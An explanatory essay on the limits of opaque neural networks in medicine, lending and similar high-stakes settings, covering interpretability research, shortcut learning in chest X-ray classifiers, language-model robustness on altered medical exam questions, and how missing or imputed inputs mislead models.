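# The limits of black-box neural networks in high-stakes decisions

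## What is a black-box model?

A black-box model is one whose users cannot tell why it produced a given output. A model here is a procedure that takes facts about a case, such as a patient's pulse and temperature, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the patient will get worse overnight. The procedure may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or it may be easy to follow but kept secret by the company that owns it.

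A black-box model's opacity matters far more in high-stakes decisions than in recommending films. High-stakes decisions are those where errors can seriously harm a person or the public, such as whether to treat a patient, refuse a loan or cut power to a district. Decision-makers need to notice when an output is wrong, and they often have to justify their decisions afterwards. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs produce the output, so decision-makers can check that process. With a black box, they have to rely on other evidence, mostly how well the model performed in the past.

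Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models and image recognition, are the usual example of a black box, even though the engineers who build them can print out every number they contain.

### How a neural network computes

A neural network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results plus a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the nonlinearity, to the total. One common nonlinearity turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking the outputs of the one before, and the layers between the inputs and the final output are called "hidden". Without the nonlinearity, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

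This example network is invented and isn't medically valid. It has two hidden units and two inputs, pulse and temperature, which are each 0 when normal and 1 when raised.

- A = max(0, pulse − temperature)
- B = max(0, temperature − pulse)
- score = 2A + 2B − 1
- risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which squeezes any score into a probability

| Pulse | Temperature | A | B | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
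| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |

In this network, the effect of a fast pulse depends on the patient's temperature. A fast pulse raises the risk from 27% to 73% for a patient with a normal temperature, but lowers it from 73% to 27% for a patient with a fever. The weight on pulse is +1 in unit A and −1 in unit B, and neither weight shows whether a fast pulse will raise or lower a given patient's risk. The size of a weight doesn't show its importance either, because multiplying both weights into A by ten and dividing the weight out of A by ten leaves the risk for every possible patient unchanged.

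The network responds to a mismatch between pulse and temperature, and this behaviour depends on how the weights are arranged together rather than on any single weight. A careful reader can work this out because there are only seven numbers. But in the ordinary networks that OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes, each neuron connects to thousands of others. As Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explained in 2023, researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network but not why it produces the behaviour they observe.

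### How training sets the weights

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights of a real network. It starts with arbitrary weights and a collection of past cases with known outcomes. A formula called the loss measures how far each prediction was from the actual outcome, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose a patient with a raised pulse and a normal temperature did get worse. The network above predicted a 73% chance of that. A standard loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, which is 0.31. The training procedure uses calculus to find how fast the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After one small step, the pulse weight into A goes from 1 to 1.054, the weight out of A from 2 to 2.027, and the constant from −1 to −0.973. The other weights don't change, because unit B and the temperature were both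 zero for this patient. The predicted risk rises to 76%. Training a large network means repeating such steps over many cases.

A model can also fit its past cases too closely, picking up accidents of the data that will not recur. This is overfitting. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, write the aim of a very large number of methods as the average loss on past cases plus a penalty for complexity. They also give a simple guarantee for the case where an algorithm picks one model from M candidates after training on n cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases exceeds the error on the training cases by no more than

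√( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With a million candidates, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, that is about 2.9 percentage points. (Networks with continuously adjustable weights have infinitely many candidates, so they require other measures of complexity.) The guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Rudin and Carlson say that this is almost never strictly true in practice, though models typically work if the difference is small. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and it causes much of the trouble with high-stakes models.

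Nothing in this procedure rewards weights for being easy to follow, except so far as the penalty happens to favour a simple model.

### Logistic regression and boosted trees

Hospitals and lenders often use models that are not neural networks. Logistic regression, the oldest of the common ones, has no hidden units. Its score is a single weighted sum of the inputs, which the same formula as above converts to a probability. Each weight is how much the score rises when that input rises by one, whatever the other inputs are.

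Logistic regression on pulse and temperature alone cannot reproduce the little network. In a weighted sum, the scores of the two mismatched patients must add up to the same total as those of the two matched patients, so the mismatched patients cannot both score higher than the matched ones. An analyst who suspected a mismatch effect could add the gap between pulse and temperature as a third input, and the model would then give that gap a weight anyone can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for replacing black boxes, and her case depends largely on how often such repairs make the network unnecessary.

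Gradient-boosted models combine many decision trees, each a series of yes/no questions. Rudin and Carlson show a tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes. Among people with three or fewer, it predicts no arrest for those aged 26 or over, while for younger people the prediction also depends on the number of priors and any juvenile record. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each chosen to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and the final score is a weighted sum of them all. A single tree like this is easy to follow, but a model with several hundred is a black box because no one can keep them all in mind.

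### Measuring a model from the outside

A tester can measure how well any of these models performs without looking inside it. For example, if 20 of 1,000 patients in a ward get worse, and a model raises an alarm for 16 of those 20 and for 98 of the other 980, the tester can calculate that it caught 80% of the patients who got worse and raised false alarms for 10% of the rest.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the model catches, here 80%.
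- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 16 out of 114, or 14%.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of the patients given a 30% risk about 30% do get worse.

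In the example, sensitivity and specificity are respectable, but six in seven alarms are false because so few patients were going to get worse. All five measures describe a group of cases, so a doctor can't use them to determine whether the alarm for a particular patient is false.

### Kinds of opacity, and opacity to whom

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black-box model as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually the first kind. Rudin's main example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. By her account, it uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. A model that a judge can follow is therefore enough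 for the task, whatever COMPAS itself computes. Failures of such a proprietary product should not be counted as failures of neural networks.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first comes from deliberate secrecy, the second from technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is open, and the third from the scale and workings of machine learning itself. Disclosure helps against secrecy and education helps against illiteracy, but neither does much to make a model with a billion weights understandable.

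The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes between knowing a system's algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on a particular machine and dataset. The last kind of knowledge is easy to overlook. If a thermometer reported Fahrenheit to a model built for Celsius, a record of the run would reveal the error even though a perfect understanding of the algorithm would not.

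A model can also be opaque to one person and not to another. The developer has the weights but may still be unable to predict the model's behaviour from them, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes of his own industry's generative models. A doctor or judge typically has the output and perhaps a short description. Rudin points out that the COMPAS score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must weigh it separately, and many may not know that the score leaves it out. A regulator may have the power to demand the code, but would then have the same difficulty predicting the model's behaviour as the developer, and fewer staff to work on it. The person affected often has only the decision, and may not know that a model was involved.

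### How far researchers can read a network in late 2026

Mechanistic interpretability addresses the complexity problem by trying to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Single neurons were the obvious parts to study, but for years this looked hopeless because one neuron could respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts into cleaner features.

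Two papers challenged that view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence. His preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of the apparent muddle arises when a neuron's job expands to related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis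 and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

Better-controlled support followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in a related model. A second model, given these descriptions, could distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

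Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes two skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably don't conflict directly, because one can name most of a machine's parts and still be unable to account for most of what it does.

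A correct label for what a neuron does can still leave out why the model gave its answer, and that gap is the important one for high-stakes decisions. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. The label "adds John" is correct but doesn't explain why John was the right answer in either case. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Suppose a lender's network had a neuron labelled "recent missed payments", and it was active for an applicant whom the lender refused. To call missed payments the reason, the lender would have to show that the refusal depended on that neuron. Because many neurons usually contribute to a result, switching off that one might change nothing.

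Listing all the neurons involved does not give a usable reason either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts how many neurons a model must keep active to hold its loss within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token (a word or piece of a word). *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that the connections can mislead too, because a large weight can join two readable components that never interact on real data.

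These are studies of language and image models, mostly open ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the methods carry over to laboratories' unpublished designs. A hospital that buys a sealed product cannot tell either. The research already has practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, although neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the job. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its effort from a complete account of how networks work to safety problems it can help with in the next 6 to 18 months. Clinicians and loan officers who need a short reason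 today mostly have post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output and which can be wrong about what the model computed.

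## Does a neural network reason or only recognise patterns?

Nobody can yet inspect a large network well enough to see why it gave a particular answer, so researchers mostly have to use its behaviour to judge whether it reasons. This requires definitions that can be tested from behaviour. A network is recognising patterns if it gives a case the answer that went with similar cases in the past. It is reasoning if its answer stays the same when only surface features of the case change, and changes when the logic of the case changes.

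Suppose a model recommends amoxicillin for a patient with pneumonia. The recommendation should stay the same if the patient's name or the order of the symptoms changes, but it should change if the patient is allergic to penicillin, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. A model that fails either test is relying on resemblance to past cases, at least for that question. Passing is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on enough allergic patients could also pass by resemblance. The most informative tests therefore use cases unlike those in the training data. A model can also pass on one task and fail on another.

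The question differs for fixed-task classifiers and language models. For a classifier that only labels X-rays, for example, the practical question is whether it uses the features its developers intended. A language model can write out intermediate steps and attempt problems it was not specifically trained on, so it at least has the opportunity to reason.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when stars and moons could appear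 anywhere. It had learned location instead of shape, and nothing in the training images showed that the labels referred to shape.

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network might learn by the tests they pass:

| Rule | Training images | New images, same arrangement | New images, different arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise the training images | Passes | Fails | Fails |
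| Go by location | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then have the same arrangement, so the test cannot show whether the network uses location or shape. Rudin and Carlson's statistical guarantee doesn't help either, because it covers only new cases from the same source, where a shortcut works as well as the intended rule.

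Shortcuts arise partly from the data. Most photographs of cows show grass, so grass predicts "cow", and networks trained on such photographs fail to recognise a cow at the beach. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because most of the new cows will also be on grass. Training contributes too, because it rewards any feature that separates the categories, even one that isn't essential to the object. Image networks rely so heavily on texture that they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The design of the network can rule out particular shortcuts. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons.

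Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

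The network also did worse when tested on each training hospital separately, with an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and scored every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would correctly rank a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, about 73% of the time. In about 25% of pairs, both images would come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

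The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

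This shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital, not that it did. An experiment by Zech and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained networks on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
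|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on. But every network trained on unequal rates of the diagnosis did worse in Indiana than the one trained on equal rates. A developer who saw only the results from the training hospitals would have chosen the worst of the five networks for use elsewhere.

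The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital performed only slightly worse in Indiana, and the drop could have been due to chance. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images was more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia than the labelling at the other hospitals, so some of the differences between hospitals may come from the labelling.

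Many of the networks built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this flaw. Their developers took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 COVID-19 images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 NIH images. They also built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from the networks' own sources, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other dataset, depending on which dataset they had trained on. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing,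 so the networks lost roughly half of their apparent skill on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left/right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained networks to alter an uninfected patient's X-ray until it looked like one from the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also the markers and borders. The researchers then swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. In the pair they show, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. A marker has no bearing on whether someone is infected, so the network clearly failed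 the surface test.

Changing the model didn't remove the gap, which appeared in all ten network designs the researchers tried. It also appeared with logistic regression, but a person could not have followed that model either, because its inputs were 1,024 features extracted by a network. Joseph Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that better data had made far more difference than new designs.

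Testing a network at another hospital can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would still score well at every hospital where treated patients have tubes, but it would miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. A network can also use the fact that a doctor ordered a test as a shortcut.

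Careful data collection can reduce the problem. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network that performed consistently, scoring 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets, although it detected only about half of the infected patients at the chosen alarm threshold. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested for shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals, which could still contain other shortcuts. Even so, these results suggest that a score of 0.99 on this task should have made developers suspicious of their data.

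### Medical exam questions with the answer removed

Language models score highly on medical exams. They could do this by working through each case or by recognising the kind of answer that usually goes with it. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set based on medical exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was now the right choice, 68 questions remained. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions.

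| Model | Original questions | Modified questions | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's running text assigns three of the middle drops to different models. These figures follow its table.)

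Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. The large drops are well beyond chance, even with 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's drop is less certain because it is a net loss of only six questions. If the substitution made no difference, each changed answer would be as likely to improve as to worsen. A split as uneven as six losses and no gains, in either direction, would then happen about 3% of the time, and one as uneven as seven losses and one gain about 7% of the time. The published 95% interval for this drop is 2.7 to 18.9 points. The bounds of all six published intervals are multiples of 1/74, so the researchers seem to have calculated them on 74 questions rather than 68.

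The bigger problem is that the substitution changed more than one thing. Models may avoid "none" options because such options are seldom correct in the exams they trained on. The modified questions are also harder, because exam questions often ask for the best next step, and choosing the best option is easier than establishing that every option besides "none" is wrong. No physicians took the modified version, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. Asking the models to judge each option separately would have helped distinguish medical errors, where a model accepts a wrong option, from trouble with the format, where it rejects every wrong option but still doesn't choose "none".

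The scores on the modified questions also count against the idea that these models were only matching patterns. A model that always chose the option most like the answers it had seen would hardly ever choose "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1 chose it correctly 57 times out of 68, and even Llama did so 29 times. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy.

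Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Another asked how to measure blood pressure when a limb is missing, and OpenAI's o1 proposed using the forehead, with special cuffs that do not exist. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, while five physicians averaged 66%. The models were also overconfident, giving consistent answers across repeated runs even when those answers were wrong.

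These results show a weakness in models from around the end of 2024, but not a difference in kind between models and doctors, who missed a third of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally established that the questions measure fixation on familiar answers, and that doctors are unlikely to meet patients like those in the questions.

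Newer models still depend heavily on the format of a question. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested models on 2,576 questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, the average accuracy of its twelve main models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. When shown only the options, the best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. This suggests that those questions were in their training data, although a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options.

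Memory doesn't appear to explain most of the scores. For every model, the largest group of questions, between 56% and 71% of the total, was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. The drop in scores when the options were removed is harder to interpret, because people would also find that version harder and Nananukul and Kejriwal give no human score for it. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides medical reasoning into proposing possible diagnoses, working out what each would predict, and weighing the evidence as it comes in. A multiple-choice question already lists the possible answers, so the score doesn't measure how well a model proposes diagnoses, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

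### Diagnosis without a list of answers

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a *Science* study in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

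It is hard to choose the next question by matching a whole case to a remembered one, because the case is still incomplete. But the system may have benefited from having seen some of the journal's published cases. The study also measured whether the diagnoses were right, which is different from testing whether a diagnosis changes when it should after the case is altered. The study is strong evidence that the system can diagnose, but weaker evidence about how it does so.

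*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on the records of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. All ten models came closer to the specialists' diagnoses, on average, than the hospital's ward diagnoses did. Memorised exam questions can hardly explain this result, because the cases came from patient records. The study excluded cases in which an essential investigation was missing, which made the task tidier than ordinary ward work.

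Bassett and colleagues also scored the quality of the models' written reasoning, and these scores closely tracked the scores for diagnosis (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order). This correlation doesn't rule out superficial matching, because a jury of three language models gave both scores without access to the patient's notes. The jury was given only each model's output and the specialists' reference answer, so it could not check whether the reasoning fitted the patient. It would tend to give an argument for the correct diagnosis a high score however the model had arrived at that diagnosis.

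Easy cases would also produce a correlation between correct diagnoses and good written reasoning. A model that recognised a typical heart attack could name it and then write a textbook justification, but it would do badly at both with an unusual case. Scoring the written reasoning for quality cannot show whether it produced the answer. A better test would be to remove the finding the diagnosis depends on and see whether the diagnosis changes.

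### A proof that nobody had written before

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that a language model can reason. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

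Claude had no earlier proof to recall. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, however much it resembles steps in other proofs. Pattern recognition probably helped suggest steps to try, as it does for human mathematicians, but resemblance alone does not produce a long chain of valid steps to a new result. Alpöge guided the approach, but by his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude was well ahead by the end.

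Neural networks can therefore do more than match patterns, but they may still rely on pattern matching in a particular case, and this matters in a hospital. A fixed-task classifier uses whatever separates its training cases, which may be the disease or the X-ray machine, and a good score on similar cases doesn't show which. A language model may be able to reason and still answer a particular question by recognising it. In mathematics, a program like Lean can catch invalid steps before anyone relies on the result. No such program exists for a diagnosis, so a hospital has to alter cases itself, for instance by swapping X-ray markers or adding an allergy, and check that the output changes only when it should.

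## What does a model do when inputs are missing or wrong?

Tests that add an allergy to a case or swap an X-ray marker leave all the other facts present and correct, but real cases often have gaps. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* that some measurements are missing for more than 90% of patients. Some loan applicants have almost no credit history, and grid operators lose readings when a sensor fails.

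An ordinary neural network can't ignore a missing temperature reading as a doctor can, because it multiplies every input by a weight and there is no number that means "not measured". Someone has to choose a number to put in its place. The network then calculates its output as usual, and nothing in the output shows that the reading was made up.

### Choosing a number for an empty slot

The invented network from the first section, which takes pulse and temperature as inputs (0 for normal, 1 for raised), shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a patient has a fast pulse, nobody has taken their temperature, and 30% of patients have a raised temperature, whatever their pulse.

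| Number in the temperature slot | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 0, meaning normal | 73% |
| −1, a code for "missing" | 95% |
| 0.3, the average temperature | 60% |
| 0 and then 1, averaging the two risks 70:30 | 59% |

The code −1 gives the highest risk because it never appeared in the training data, so the network processes it as a temperature far below normal. The last row is correct if the network is accurate on complete cases and the temperature is missing for reasons unrelated to its value. If nurses skip the thermometer only when a patient feels cool, 73% is closer to the true risk. The best estimate therefore depends on why the temperature is missing, which hospital records seldom state.

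Developers can avoid the choice during training by discarding every patient with a gap, but this tends to leave them with the sickest patients. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. Discarding also doesn't help when a new patient with a gap needs a prediction.

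Many developers don't report how they handled missing data. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 published models that predict bloodstream infections in patients with catheters. The developers of 11 of these models reported neither how much data was missing nor how they had handled it.

### Why values are missing

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin classified the reasons for missing data. In the definitions below, X stands for all the inputs, X_obs for the recorded ones, and M for which inputs are missing. The examples come from *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) and concern lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

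- Values are missing completely at random if Pr(M | X) = Pr(M), so that every patient has the same chance of a gap. A power cut that wipes out a batch of lactate results is an example.
- Values are missing at random if Pr(M | X) = Pr(M | X_obs), so that the recorded facts account for the gaps. This happens if nurses measure lactate less often in trauma patients and the record shows who had trauma.
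- Values are missing not at random if the chance of a gap also depends on something unrecorded, such as the lactate level itself. This happens if nurses skip the test when they expect a low result.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps in that case are systematic. Nobody can prove from the data that values are missing at random, because a test would need the missing values (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022, *The Missing Indicator Method*).

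Analysts can still learn something about why values are missing. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict which values were missing from a set of intensive care records. The models could predict almost perfectly whether a patient's sodium level was missing, mainly from whether anyone had measured bilirubin, because the blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. Urea was more likely to be missing when the patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors ordered fewer blood tests for patients who seemed well.

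Patients with a missing value are sometimes sicker than those with a recorded one. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) studied 678 patients admitted to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-speed accidents. They suggest that staff may not measure blood oxygen when a patient looks stable, but 40% of the patients with no entry for low oxygen turned out to have severe injuries, compared with 18% of those with an entry.

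### How filled-in values mislead a model

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The simplest common version, mean imputation, uses the average of the recorded values. It assumes that patients without a measurement are similar, on average, to patients with one.

Chen and colleagues show what happens when they are not. They used an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

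score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Each f is a curve that a person can look at. The model can also include a few pairs of inputs, shown as heatmaps. One input in the intensive care data was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. A low ratio means a higher risk of death. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, generally because doctors assumed it was normal, and the gaps had been filled with the average, 323.6.

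The curve for the P/F ratio dipped sharply at about 323. Most of the patients at that value were fairly healthy people whose ratio nobody had measured, so the model gave them a low risk. It would give the same low contribution to a patient whose measured ratio really was about 323 and who was in more danger. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably have missed the problem, because the model's predictions for the unmeasured 60% were reasonable and its accuracy hardly suffered.

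In one set of pneumonia records, heart rate was missing for 91% of patients and had been entered as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, a range that includes every normal rate. The model filled this gap with a flat line between the dangerously slow and dangerously fast rates. As a result, it added 0.22 to the risk score for a normal heart rate but subtracted 0.04 for a rate of zero. Because the score is logarithmic, recording a patient's normal heart rate instead of leaving it missing would raise their predicted odds of death by about 30%. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

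More sophisticated methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other values. Nearest-neighbour imputation averages the values of the most similar patients. MissForest predicts each missing value with a large set of decision trees and repeats this until the estimates stabilise. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values, makes a prediction with each and pools the results, so the final prediction reflects uncertainty about the missing value. Multiple imputation normally assumes that values are missing at random. The other two methods also rely on patients with similar records having similar values, whether or not those values were measured.

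That assumption probably failed for the P/F ratio. Nearest-neighbour imputation and MissForest learned from the measured patients, who were sicker, so they filled in ratios that were probably too low. This put healthy patients among those with bad lungs and lowered the predicted risk across ratios from 0 to 800, whereas mean imputation distorted the curve at a single point. Nobody knows the true ratios, so Chen and colleagues inferred the error from how doctors usually decide whom to test.

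Chen and colleagues expect a neural network trained on the pneumonia records to make much the same mistake about heart rate, but the network would have no curve to inspect. A tester could find the mistake by changing the heart rate in many cases and watching the output, but only if they thought to try heart rate. The effect might also differ from patient to patient because a network's inputs interact.

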